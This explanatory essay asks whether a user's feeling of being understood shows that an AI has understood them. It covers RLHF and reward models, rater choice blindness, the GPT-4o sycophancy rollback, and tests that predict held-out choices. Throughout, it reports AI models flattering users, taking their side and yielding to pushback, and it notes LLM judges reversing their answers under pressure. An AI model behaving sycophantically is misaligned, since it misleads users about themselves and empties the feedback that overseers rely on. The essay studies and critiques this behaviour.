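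Questions can improve both an AI's accuracy and the user's impression of it, provided the AI uses the answers. They also show the user where the AI is going wrong, as when one participant noticed that PAIR's questions were not on the right track. So the things that make people feel understood are not always misleading.

Memory had a similar effect. One participant was pleased when PAIR remembered her new habit of going to a café after work and called it a good change. But 12 of the 19 reported that it had forgotten things. One had to repeat everything she had told it earlier that day, and another found that PAIR treated an event from three days before as current. Users in *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes* (2026) also wanted more than a repetition of their own words, and credited chatbots with understanding when the chatbots remembered relevant details,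 engaged with a problem in depth or recognised feelings the users had not mentioned.

Still, an AI can meet much of that standard without knowing much about the user. *SENSE-7* (2025) describes a participant who told a chatbot about struggling to support their family. The chatbot replied that this sounded like a lot of pressure and stress, and the participant called the reply "spot on". The reply was correct, but it would have been for almost anyone who wrote the same message. A chatbot can name an unstated emotion by knowing how people usually feel in that situation, which is another form of stereotype accuracy.

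In *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*, Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues (2026) compared 3,265 AI replies with 1,290 human ones, all written to people seeking support. They labelled the phrases in each reply according to ten tactics, such as paraphrasing, reassurance and advice. In the first of their two studies, almost every AI reply contained a paraphrase, and at least nine in ten said the person's feelings were normal or justified. A typical reply began with paraphrasing and reassurance, then gave advice or information. This pattern fitted about 90 percent of the AI replies and 61 percent of the human ones.

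Readers rated the three models' replies as more empathetic than the human replies, with averages of 4.14 to 4.20 for the models and 3.71 for the humans. The models' understanding of individuals probably doesn't explain the difference, since they used much the same formula for everyone. The formula requires some basic comprehension, because it includes a paraphrase that has to fit the particular message. But a paraphrase followed by reassurance can make a reply feel attentive even when the AI has drawn no conclusions about the person.

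The models rarely asked questions in the first study, where between 1 and 11 percent of replies contained one, depending on the model. This seems to conflict with what PAIR's users valued, but the models were answering posts from the forum site Reddit, and each reply had to be complete on its own. In a continuing conversation, people can answer questions, and a chatbot that never asks any will probably seem less interested.

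According to research reviewed in *Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication* (2026), people feel heard when a reply encourages them to say more, validates their emotions and demonstrates understanding, while unsolicited advice tends to have the opposite effect. If an assistant correctly concluded that Ruth valued security and told her to keep her job, she might still feel less understood than if it had only sympathised.

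### The effect of knowing that it is an AI

An experiment that Yin, Jia and Wakslak published in 2024 separated the effect of a reply's quality from the effect of readers' beliefs about who wrote it. According to *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025), people recorded themselves talking about a complicated personal situation, and 501 of them received a written reply from either another person or Microsoft's Bing Chat. They then rated how heard the reply made them feel. The AI's replies made people feel more heard than the human replies did, but people who believed a reply came from an AI felt less heard than those who believed it came from a human.

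Later experiments have mostly found the same two effects. A 2026 review cited by Gueorguieva and colleagues combined 19 comparisons of AI and human replies. The AI's replies were rated higher in all 19, by an average of 0.54 standard deviations. If ratings follow bell curves, a reader would rate an AI's reply above a human's about 65 percent of the time. But people rate a reply lower when they learn that an AI wrote or helped to write it.

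The second effect matters most for anyone who uses felt understanding as a measure of accuracy. When the label changes, the reply and its accuracy about the person stay the same, but how understood the person feels changes. *The AI Side of the Human-AI Companion Relationship* (2026) explains this by separating two judgements, one about the reply and one about its source. People may reasonably care about both. Someone who hears that a stranger spent ten minutes thinking about her problem has learned something that matters to her, even if it doesn't make the stranger's reply more accurate.

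Ruth knows that she is talking to an AI, so this effect should make her less likely to feel understood, but it may not make her more sceptical of a description of her values. Users of KnowMe deferred to it as an expert on their personality, and Lee and colleagues' participants found an invented prediction more valid when it supposedly came from an AI than when it supposedly came from astrology. People can doubt that an AI cares about them and still trust it to analyse them. The users in *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes* experienced chatbots as understanding without believing that the chatbots shared their emotions or cared about them, and one user valued a chatbot's advice partly because they thought it rested on scientific evidence.

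### Models that know what people like to read

Direct tests of models also show a gap between pleasing people and reading them correctly. In *AttuneBench* (Lubrano, Sayed and colleagues, 2026), 11 people held 200 conversations with chatbots. At each turn, participants could label their emotions, and they compared three possible replies: the chatbot's original, a version revised to suit their preferences, and one they had written themselves. The study then tested how well 11 models could predict the labels and preferences.

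The models that best predicted participants' preferences were often not the best at identifying emotions. Claude Opus 4.7 came first at predicting which of two replies a participant preferred, with 65 percent correct compared with 50 percent for guessing. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 came first at identifying emotions when near misses earned partial credit. Five of the 11 models ranked the replies in an order that was, on average, negatively correlated with the participant's own.

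Part of this independence is probably noise, because there were few participants and ten of the models were almost equally good at naming the exact emotion, so their order on that test means little. But the models differed far more at predicting preferences than at recognising emotions. They were also poor at predicting whether they were succeeding. Participants had rated their chatbot on four aspects of emotional intelligence, and all the models were worst at predicting the rating for understanding.

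## User approval as a training signal

The experiments so far used user approval as a measurement. Developers also train models on it, which can change how well it measures understanding. Rewarding answers that users approve of will make an assistant produce more of them, because its descriptions of users become either more accurate or more agreeable.

### From ratings to a reward model

Many developers use a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. The developer then trains a second model, the reward model, to give every answer a score that reproduces those choices. In the usual version,

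chance that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

so a gap of one point means that people would pick A 73 percent of the time, and a gap of three points means 95 percent. Next, the assistant writes answers to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes this process for ChatGPT. OpenAI combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it.

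A reward model is trained on which answers people picked, without their reasons. If people sometimes pick an answer because it agrees with them, agreement will raise an answer's score just as accuracy does. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses the consequences using an idealised model, in which training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(strength × score) and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1.

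This training can turn a slight preference among raters into a near-certain behavior in the assistant. Suppose that before training, an assistant gives Ruth an agreeable description 30 percent of the time and a less welcome one otherwise. If raters would pick the agreeable one 55 percent of the time, it scores 0.2 points higher than the other. Training at a strength of 5 then raises the share of agreeable descriptions to 54 percent, a strength of 10 to 76 percent, and a strength of 20 to 96 percent.

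The effect is much smaller if the assistant rarely gives the agreeable answer to begin with. A strength of 10 raises a 1 percent share only to 7 percent. This protects well-known facts better than claims about Ruth's values, where the evidence is thin and several descriptions are plausible.

Shapira and colleagues also tested public reward models on factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. On 30 to 40 percent of the questions, the agreeing replies scored higher on average. When the researchers had an assistant write more replies to these questions and kept the highest-scoring reply to each, agreement became more common. On the remaining questions, the same procedure made agreement less common, so optimising for human preferences often helped.

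They suspect that the bias is worst when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answer, because people favour answers that match their own beliefs. They did not test this, but a user rating a description of herself would be an extreme case. They propose subtracting points from answers that agree with a false belief. That works only if the developer knows which beliefs are false, and nobody knows whether Ruth is wrong about her own values.

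### How training can empty a thumbs-up

Suppose half of an assistant's descriptions of users' values are right, and users approve 80 percent of the right ones and 40 percent of the wrong ones. Given 100 right and 100 wrong descriptions, they approve 80 right ones and 40 wrong ones, so an approved description has a 67 percent chance of being right. The developer then trains the assistant on these ratings, and approval rises to 95 percent for right descriptions and 85 percent for wrong ones. If half the descriptions are still right, an approved description now has a 53 percent chance of being right.

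Satisfaction has risen from 60 to 90 percent over the same period. This would look like a large improvement on a company's dashboard, but the assistant is wrong as often as before, and its users' approval is now almost useless for judging whether it is right.

Training might also make the assistant more accurate, in which case more of the approved descriptions would be right. But at these approval rates, a user's agreement would still add very little to what the developer already knew.

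The assistant doesn't need to deceive anyone for this to happen. Hyman found the most acceptable mixture of flattery and mild criticism by trying out sketches on students. Training on ratings is a similar process of trial and selection, but automatic, and it will reinforce vague wording, warmth and compliments if those raise the score. A false approval rate measured before a training update may therefore not hold after it. Yun's participants approved about half of the answers written from random value scores, but an assistant trained on such approvals could get a higher approval rate with equally empty answers.

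Rejections keep their accuracy better than approvals in this example. Before training, users reject 20 right descriptions and 60 wrong ones. Afterwards, they reject 5 right ones and 15 wrong ones. Three-quarters of the rejected descriptions are wrong in both cases, but after training there are only a quarter as many rejections to learn from.

### Whether raters know what they chose

The calculation assumes that a recorded rating reflects a real preference. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested this by applying the choice-blindness method to the kind of comparison used to train reward models. Fifty online workers each read 20 pairs of AI answers and picked the better one in each pair. For four of the pairs, Wu showed them the rejected answer on the next page, told them they had chosen it, and asked for their reasons.

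The workers objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps (9 percent), and 39 of the 50 workers objected to none. One worker had picked an answer that explained Lucifer's name "morning star" by referring to the planet Venus. The page then showed the other answer, which said that Lucifer was a planet, and the worker praised it as specific and accurate.

Forty-two of the explanations referred to the content of the swapped answer, as that worker's did, and another 71 were too vague to match either answer. But 69 matched the answer the worker had originally chosen, so in about a third of cases people seem to have written about what they remembered liking, perhaps without reading the page closely. Nine workers who had not objected to any swap described the trick in a questionnaire afterwards, so, as in the earlier experiments, some people may have noticed without saying so at the time.

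Wu's raters judged unfamiliar text on subjects they may not have cared about, rather than descriptions of their own values. People noticed about half of the reversals of their moral opinions, so they would probably notice more errors about themselves than these workers did. Each worker also saw only one answer when giving reasons, whereas a professional rater may have both in view. The 91 percent figure doesn't estimate how many training labels are wrong, since developers don't secretly swap their raters' choices. The workers agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56 percent of the time, when coin tosses would give 50. This is a more direct sign that labels are unreliable, although some of the disagreement may reflect differences in taste.

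A developer might replace human raters with language models. Wu tested 15 models, all from 2025 or earlier. Each model chose between two answers and gave its reasons, and Wu then calmly told it that it had chosen the other answer. Nine models accepted this false claim at most 1.5 percent of the time, and the other six between 4 and 33 percent of the time. The models could reread their reasons, which made the task easier. When they had stated only their choice, four models did significantly worse, and DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5 to 51.7 percent. Six models still corrected nearly every false claim. The abstract's statement that blindness to the switch surged to over 50 percent describes only DeepSeek-R1.

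Most of the models did much worse under pressure. Wu correctly told them which answer they had chosen, but added that the other was much better and that they should reconsider. Among the 13 models with usable results (a coding error spoiled the test for two others), the median model switched answers 91.4 percent of the time. A judge that reverses itself that often without hearing a new argument can't serve as an independent check on what users like to hear, even though changing one's mind about a close call isn't always a mistake and someone else's opinion is some evidence.

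### How much bad data a reward model can absorb

In a third experiment, Wu took 160,800 human comparisons that Anthropic had published, swapped the preferred and rejected answers in a randomly chosen share of them, and trained two small reward models on the altered data. Wu measured the strength of the reward signal by the average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected answers. This gap halved when 16.3 percent of the comparisons were swapped for the smaller model and 32.6 percent for the larger.

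Developers usually check how often the reward model gives the preferred answer the higher score. For the smaller model, this accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points when 10 percent of the labels were wrong, and by 4.5 points when 30 percent were wrong, so a routine check could easily miss the damage.

However, random errors that halve the signal mostly leave the ranking of answers unchanged. Suppose 95 of 100 raters prefer one answer, and random errors then reverse 16 percent of the labels. About 81 of the 100 labels still favour that answer, and the score gap that fits them is about half the original. The reward model is less confident but ranks the two answers in the same order. Errors that all lean the same way, for example towards agreeable answers, can reverse the order.

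The effect also depends on which labels are wrong. When Wu swapped the labels on the 30 percent of pairs that were the closest calls, the smaller reward model's ranking reversed on 40 percent of the test pairs, compared with 23 percent when Wu swapped the labels on the clearest pairs. The choice between "Ruth puts independence first" and "Ruth puts security first" is probably a close call, since both descriptions fit much of what she has said.

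Finally, Wu used the smaller reward model to pick the best of up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts. Swapping half the training labels left them with no information, and the chosen answers were then no better than random ones. Yet the reward model's scores kept rising as it had more answers to choose from, so a developer who looked only at those scores would have thought the answers were improving.

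### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI had a similar problem with an update to GPT-4o, a model that ChatGPT used at the time. It released the update on April 25, 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other changes. It believes these changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

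Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it, but some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy, and it released the model because of the users' response. It later called this decision wrong. In its first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

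This is a company's early account of its own mistake, and because several changes were released together, it can't show how much the thumbs-up data contributed. It is clearer that users' approval failed to catch the problem. A few experienced testers raised doubts, and they were judging whether the model behaved as intended, not whether they enjoyed it.

OpenAI also noticed cases where memory of a user made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence that this happens broadly. MIT EECS's *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable* (2026) reports that context from long conversations can lead a model to mirror the user's views. An assistant that has talked to Ruth for months has more evidence about her values, but it can also repeat more of her opinions back to her.

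### Why people reward agreement

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured how an AI's agreement with users affects their ratings of its responses. In one experiment, 800 people each recalled a real conflict with someone and discussed it with an AI that either took their side or did not. Those whose AI took their side were about 25 percent more convinced that they had been right and 10 percent less willing to make amends. They also rated the AI's responses as better.

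Two further experiments with imagined conflicts gave similar results. Across all three, participants rated the sycophantic responses 9 to 15 percent higher in quality. They often called the sycophantic AI "objective", "fair" or "honest". In the live chats, the AI supported or opposed people regardless of what had happened, so participants were rewarding agreement rather than accuracy. Telling people that a response came from an AI made them trust it less but did not reduce its effect on their judgement.

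The experiments compared responses that approved of what someone had done with responses that disapproved. They included no neutral responses because people tended to read those as approving. An assistant's description of Ruth's values would usually be less pointed than a verdict on a quarrel, so the difference in ratings might be smaller.

Cheng and colleagues also compared 11 models with people and found that the models affirmed users' actions 49 percent more often. On 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where readers had decided that the poster was in the wrong, the models took the poster's side 51 percent of the time.

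### Where sycophancy comes from and how common it is now

Early research attributed models' tendency to agree with users to preference training. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) recounts that Sharma and colleagues (2024) analysed Anthropic's comparison data and found that people were more likely to prefer responses that matched the user's beliefs. Training models to satisfy those preferences sometimes made them less truthful. But Perez and colleagues had reported in 2022 that large models agreed with users' opinions before any such training, and that the training made no difference.

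Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) partly explain the conflict in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*. They tested 13 versions of small open models, from before and after this kind of training, on multiple-choice questions. If the prompt contained a claim such as "I think the answer is B", even the untrained versions moved towards B, and they moved further when the claim came from a professor than from an unreliable source. But if the model had already answered and the user merely objected, the untrained versions mostly kept their answers. Every trained version gave up its answers more often than the untrained model it came from.

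An assistant could make both kinds of mistake with Ruth. If she says she has always needed her freedom, the assistant may give that remark more weight than her nine years in the same job. If it tells her that she puts security first and she objects, it may simply agree with her.

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) reports that an automated classifier found sycophancy in 9 percent of about 38,000 conversations from March and April 2026 in which people asked Claude what to do in their personal lives. The share was 25 percent for conversations about relationships and 38 percent for those about spirituality. Sycophancy appeared in 18 percent of conversations in which users pushed back and 9 percent of those in which they did not.

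Anthropic then trained newer models on invented conversations about relationships. Another copy of Claude graded the responses against the company's written principles instead of a user's approval. In conversations about relationships, one of these models, Claude Opus 4.7, was sycophantic about half as often as its predecessor. The two models also differed in other ways, so Anthropic does not credit the new training with the whole improvement. Claude also did most of the grading used to measure sycophancy, so the absolute rates are less certain than the comparison between the models.

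Other recent measurements are less encouraging. Gubailovsky's news report *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше* (November 2026) describes a study in which Stanford researchers repeated tests for 50 known quirks on 20 language models released between mid-2024 and late 2026. Nearly half the quirks had practically disappeared, but three had grown, including the tendency to go along with the user. The same month, BusinessGreen's *'Sycophantic by design'* reported a study by UNESCO and University College London in which users could quickly get popular models to abandon established climate facts.

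These results don't necessarily contradict Anthropic's, because researchers use "sycophancy" to mean different things. Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* that one test ranked Google's Gemini as the most sycophantic model and another ranked it as the least. The first test measured whether models gave in to factual objections, and the second measured how they responded to people seeking advice. OpenAI said it had made GPT-5 less sycophantic, yet the model did badly on the advice test.

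Ye and colleagues reviewed 70 papers, of which 44 covered models that openly give in to a user's factual or logical error, 12 covered open praise of the user's character or abilities, and only one covered subtler ways of affirming them. Telling Ruth that she puts independence first, if that is how she likes to see herself, falls into one of the last two groups. A good score for standing by facts is therefore weak evidence of how a model would describe her.

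### Corrections, continued use and later ratings

Ratings do carry information about helpfulness. In Shapira and colleagues' tests, reward models trained on human preferences scored corrections higher than agreement on most questions. OpenAI says that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Anthropic tested its newer models on real conversations that users had submitted through the feedback buttons, using ones in which older models had been sycophantic. That seems a sound use of ratings, because the company used them to find conversations worth examining and relied on other standards to judge what was wrong.

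*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) argues that people's judgments of which answer is better will always mix up agreement with quality, however many ratings a developer collects, and that rules about what a model must not do are a better signal. The paper doesn't test this argument, but the calculation above also suggests that objections stay useful for longer than approval does. A correction also gives the assistant more information than a thumbs-down. If Ruth writes that she refused the partnership because she didn't trust her friend with money, the assistant learns which inference was wrong and why.

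Still, a correction can be mistaken, and an assistant that always gives in will hide the mistake. Suppose it rewrites its description each time Ruth objects, until she is satisfied. Her final approval then shows only that she stopped objecting. Atwell and colleagues, cited by Ye and colleagues, call a model sycophantic if it moves towards the user's position further than the evidence justifies. Ruth's objection is evidence, so the assistant should usually change its estimate somewhat. A developer could record the original description and the objection as well as the version she accepted.

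Continued use is a poor substitute for ratings. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' study were 13 percent more likely to say they would return to the AI that took their side. They reported only an intention, but OpenAI's trial of the GPT-4o update measured actual use as well as ratings, and it revealed no problem either.

Later ratings are more promising, though the evidence for them is indirect. In the Swedish experiment that swapped people's political answers, more than half of the shift in opinion had disappeared after a week. If an assistant's descriptions influence people in a similar way, a rating given a week later would reflect that influence less than an immediate one. Anthropic has proposed following up with people after Claude gives them guidance, but has not reported any results.

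Waiting helps most if something happens in the meantime that could prove the description wrong. Ruth might visit a workshop, see the rent, and notice whether she feels relieved or disappointed when someone else takes the space. But if she rates the description only after opening a business, the rating may depend on how the business is doing. A bad first year could make her reject a description that was right about what she valued when she signed the lease.

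## Testing an AI on choices it has not seen

Researchers can check what an AI has learned about a user by hiding some of her decisions, having the AI predict them and counting how often it is right. The user never rates the predictions, so flattering her can't raise the score.

### How the test works

Suppose Ruth lists 60 decisions from the past few years, such as which jobs she applied for, whether she took extra shifts and what she did with a tax refund. A researcher gives the AI the first 40, along with everything she had told the assistant up to then, and hides the last 20 to test its predictions. For each of these hidden decisions, called held-out choices, the AI sees the options Ruth had and predicts which one she took.

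The order matters because later chats often reveal earlier decisions. If Ruth complained to the assistant about the friend whose partnership she had refused, an AI with access to that chat could look up the answer. The assistant must also have had no part in the decision. If it advised her against a job and then correctly predicts that she turned it down, she may have followed its advice.

Researchers then compare the AI's score with what someone could score without knowing Ruth. Guessing at random between two options would get about 10 of the 20 choices right. Predicting that Ruth would choose what most people choose might get 12 right, and predicting that she would choose what most office workers with children choose might get 13. An AI that also gets 13 right has shown no knowledge of Ruth herself.

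The demographic guess should come from real people's answers. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, gave four language models people's demographic details and had them answer survey questions as those people. On questions about values from 63 countries, the models were 11 to 22 percentage points less accurate than simple methods based on how similar people had really answered. The models' answers also depended too much on demographics. Politics explains about 1.5 percent of the variation in Americans' confidence in banks, but up to 67 percent of the variation in a model's answers. A researcher who uses a language model to make the demographic guess may therefore make the test too easy to pass.

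### The retest ceiling

People don't always give the same answer twice, and this limits how well anyone can predict them. If Ruth answers 100 questions, answers them again two weeks later and matches herself on 80, her retest ceiling is 80 percent. Many researchers report normalised accuracy, which divides the AI's agreement with a person by her agreement with herself. An AI that matches 68 of Ruth's answers scores

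0.68 / 0.80 = 0.85.

This is easy to misread as 85 percent of answers correct. It also makes weak predictors look good. If the most common answer to each question is right 60 percent of the time, its normalised accuracy is 0.75, though it contains nothing about Ruth. A stricter measure is how far the AI gets from the most common answer towards the ceiling:

(0.68 − 0.60) / (0.80 − 0.60) = 0.40

An AI can also exceed the ceiling, which gives it a normalised accuracy above 1. Someone who would say yes to a question on 90 percent of occasions gives the same answer twice only 82 percent of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), but an AI that always predicts yes is right 90 percent of the time.

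### Simulating people after a two-hour interview

The best-known test of this kind appears in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024). An AI interviewed 1,052 US adults about their lives and opinions for about two hours each. The participants then answered questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, and answered them again two weeks later. A language model read each interview and predicted the participant's answers.

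The original 2024 results gave a normalised accuracy of about 85 percent with the interview and about 70 percent with demographic details alone. *Identity from the Outside*, a 2026 paper on AI personality clones, rightly warns readers not to take the 85 percent for raw agreement. A later version of Park and colleagues' paper uses a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, and leaves out survey questions that overlapped with the interview. It reports these rates of agreement, from which the other two columns follow:

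| Basis of the prediction | Agreement | Normalised accuracy | Distance from commonest answer to ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 35.0% | 0.44 | |
| Commonest answer | 59.3% | 0.75 | 0 |
| Demographic details | 60.4% | 0.76 | 0.05 |
| Interview | 69.4% | 0.87 | 0.50 |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 0.92 | 0.67 |
| The person, two weeks later | 79.5% | 1 | 1 |

The model had clearly learned something about these individuals. Its predictions from the interview and survey answers matched the person 73 percent of the time, and matched what it would have predicted with no information about anyone 64 percent of the time. With only demographic details, its predictions matched the person less often (61 percent) than they matched those uninformed predictions (75 percent). A developer could run the same comparison on an assistant's predictions about Ruth.

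Some of this knowledge is not about values. The interviews stated the answer to about one question in ten and gave some basis for inferring the answer to about four in ten. In one of Park and colleagues' examples, a participant mentions being enrolled in school, so the model can infer that the person probably has no supervisor at work. This inference is sound but requires no understanding of what the person cares about.

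More conversation also helped only slightly. When the researchers randomly removed 80 percent of each interview, agreement fell from 69.4 to 67.1 percent. If the same is true of chats, an assistant that has talked to Ruth for six months may not know much more about her than it did after the first few weeks.

### Digital twins in new studies

Tests of digital twins have been much less encouraging. A digital twin is a language model that receives a person's records and answers new questions as that person. Many of these tests use a public dataset called Twin-2K-500. According to *Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins* (2026), 2,058 people answered 500 questions, and researchers held out 88 of the questions for testing. The first study of these twins reported 72 percent accuracy and a normalised accuracy of 88 percent, but did not compare the twins with guesses based on demographics.

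Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) made that comparison in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They invited people from the dataset to take part in 19 new studies, on subjects such as privacy, hiring by algorithm and sharing news, and had each person's twin answer the same questions. Accuracy was 1 minus the average error as a share of the answer scale's range. If a person answers 5 on a seven-point scale and the twin answers 6, the accuracy is 0.83.

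By this measure the twins scored 0.748. The same model scored 0.746 with demographic details alone and 0.734 with no information about the person, and random answers scored 0.629. So hundreds of answers about someone's personality, abilities and economic preferences barely improved the predictions.

They did help the model tell people apart. For each question, Peng and colleagues calculated the correlation across people between the twins' answers and the real ones. It averaged 0.20 for the full twins and 0.145 with demographics alone. Their example shows how correlation can improve when accuracy does not. If two people answer 2 and 4, a model that predicts 3 for both is off by one point each time, and so is a model that predicts 3 and 5, but the second model puts them in the right order. Still, a correlation of 0.20 is weak, and it was even lower on questions where one answer is more socially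 acceptable, as is often the case with questions about values.

*Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) explains that such twins can look accurate because they mostly predict the average answer to each question. In all four of its datasets, predicting that average for everybody was more accurate than the language model's individual predictions, by 1.1 to 2.9 points out of 100.

As with distinctive accuracy, Ahn and colleagues then subtracted the average answer to each question. Some of the remaining variation is noise, since people's answers vary from month to month. The people in Twin-2K-500 had answered some questions twice, about four weeks apart, and the researchers used these answers to estimate that 61 percent of the remaining variation was stable, which is the most that predictions could explain. The twins' predictions explained 5 percent, about a twelfth of that maximum.

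Most of the stable variation was specific to particular questions, and only a little came from some people giving higher answers than others to everything. The question-specific variation is what matters for values, because Schwartz's correction removes a person's general tendency to give high answers. The twins captured about a tenth of this question-specific variation, compared with 58 percent for people's own earlier answers to the same questions.

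In Peng and colleagues' studies, training a model on people's answers increased the spread of its predictions from 63 to 93 percent of the human spread. But Ahn and colleagues found that the trained model captured less of what was specific to each person than the untrained one. A company that checks only whether its simulated users vary as much as real ones would see the training as an improvement.

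It is not obvious why Park and colleagues' simulations did so much better, but the questions probably matter more than the model. The simulations used a newer model, though GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro did no better than the older GPT-4.1 in the tests that Ahn and colleagues analysed. Park's survey asked about politics, religion and family, which the interviews also covered, while many of Peng's studies put people in unfamiliar situations. Ahn and colleagues' results also suggest that the questions matter. On ten questions about support for policies, the twins captured about a quarter of the stable, question-specific variation. On 29 other questions they captured less than a hundredth, although people's answers to those were nearly as stable.

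Models can also understand how traits go together in general and still misjudge a person. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *From Five Dimensions to Many*, gave language models 816 people's answers to 20 personality questions and had the models predict the same people's answers to nine other questionnaires. The predictions reproduced the pattern of correlations between traits very closely, but the correlations in Gemini 2.5's predictions were about 1.4 times as strong as the real ones. According to the abstract, models can "precisely predict" individuals, but the study's main measure compares patterns across the whole group. A model that exaggerates such links would too readily conclude that someone who wants a workshop puts independence first.

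### How much a written value profile carries

Researchers can also use prediction to test claims written as sentences, such as the assistant's claim about Ruth. In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) had one language model read some of a person's ratings, such as whether comments were hateful or actions were wrong, and write a short description of the values behind them. A second model read only the description and predicted ratings that the first model had not seen.

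They measured how much the description helped by the second model's loss, which is lower when the model gives a higher probability to the person's real answer. Suppose the loss is 1.00 with no information about the person, 0.80 with all the earlier ratings and 0.85 with the description. The description then carries

(1.00 − 0.85) / (1.00 − 0.80) = 75 percent

of the usable information in the ratings. On the four large datasets, the real figure was over 70 percent. Descriptions also predicted ratings better than demographic details did, except in a survey of political opinions, where party affiliation was very informative.

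A high percentage here doesn't mean the predictions were accurate, since the ratings themselves may contain little usable information. The descriptions may also be less individual than they sound. When Sorensen and colleagues replaced each person's description with the better fitting of two shared descriptions, they kept 51 percent of the information about political opinions and 60 percent of the information about toxic language. With eight shared descriptions, the predictions were roughly as good as with individual ones. On those subjects, most of what the model learned about a person was which group they belonged to. Moral judgements and hate speech were harder to reduce to a few types.

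Sorensen and colleagues left it to later work to test whether people feel that their profiles represent them. A study that measured both this and how well the profiles predict people's choices could show whether people prefer the profiles that predict them best.

### Predicting what a patient would want

In medicine, prediction may be the only option when a patient is unconscious and can't approve or reject anything. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* traces the idea of a patient preference predictor to 2007, and credits Annette Rid and David Wendler with the first formal proposal in 2014. They suggested surveying many people about their circumstances, attitudes and treatment wishes, then using the results to estimate what a similar patient would choose. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) presents the first such predictor built with machine learning,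 using data on 1,811 people in Switzerland.

In the four stroke scenarios of *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, surrogates predicted 76.5 percent of patients' answers correctly. Predicting the most common answer to each scenario for every patient would have been right about 81 percent of the time. A program could therefore predict more accurately than a patient's family without any information about that patient.

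*P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* explains that critics object to demographic predictors because they rely on what others of the same age or race tend to want, while the critics think a decision about someone's treatment should reflect that person's own values. In *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) proposed training a language model on the patient's own writings and records instead. In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, supporters of the proposal concede that some criticisms have weight but argue that they are not reasons to abandon it.

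The results on digital twins suggest that the personal version may in practice be only a demographic predictor, if the model falls back on what similar people want.

According to *Artificial intelligence and medical futility*, about 30 percent of patients change their preferences about end-of-life care in ways that are hard to predict. This is a different problem from random inconsistency in survey answers. If a patient refuses a ventilator while healthy but would accept one when ill, a program that predicts the refusal will pass a test on her earlier answers but get her treatment wrong.

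### Choosing questions that separate two accounts

Even a test with hundreds of choices can't establish whether Ruth puts independence or security first if people with either priority would make the same choices. Both kinds of people would prefer a well-paid job to a badly paid one, for example, so correctly predicting that choice doesn't help to decide which kind Ruth is.

Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020), in *Value Alignment Verification*, worked out how to pick informative questions. They wanted a short "driver's test" to establish whether a robot's values match a person's, but the same mathematics can compare two descriptions of Ruth. It treats values as weights. Each option has a certain amount of independence and security, and a person picks the option with the higher weighted total. If she picks A over B, then

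w₁ × (A₁ − B₁) + w₂ × (A₂ − B₂) > 0

where w₁ and w₂ are the weights of independence and security, and A₁, A₂, B₁ and B₂ are how much of each the options offer. Every choice rules out the weights that would have led to the other option. Here are three choices Ruth might face, with invented numbers:

| Choice | Change in independence | Change in security | If independence counts double | If security counts double |
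|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap a rigid temporary post for a flexible permanent one | +3 | +3 | +9, accepts | +9, accepts |
| Leave her job for the workshop | +3 | −3 | +3, accepts | −3, refuses |
| Work three days a week and run a part-time workshop | +3 | −1 | +5, accepts | +1, accepts |

Only Ruth's decision about leaving her job distinguishes the two accounts, but her choice about the three-day week can still show how far apart the weights are. If she refuses to leave but accepts the three-day week, she values security more than independence, but less than three times as much.

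Brown and colleagues showed that well-chosen tests can be very short. Two comparisons were enough to test a simulated robot crossing an island. They checked whether the robot preferred reaching its goal to wandering, and wandering to entering the water. Choosing the situations with the highest stakes worked less well, because many of them tested the same thing. In a driving simulation with artificial people, one test classified every robot correctly with six questions, but a pilot with real people's preferences was only 72 percent accurate. Real people may be less consistent than artificial ones, or may care about things left out of the formula used to represent their preferences.

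A developer could test the assistant's claim about Ruth by giving two copies of a model different descriptions of her. One would read that she puts independence first, and the other that she puts security first. Both would then predict a set of her choices similar to the one about leaving her job. If the second copy predicted them more accurately, the assistant's claim would be a poor guide to her choices, even though she had called it exactly right.

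### Opposite values behind the same choices

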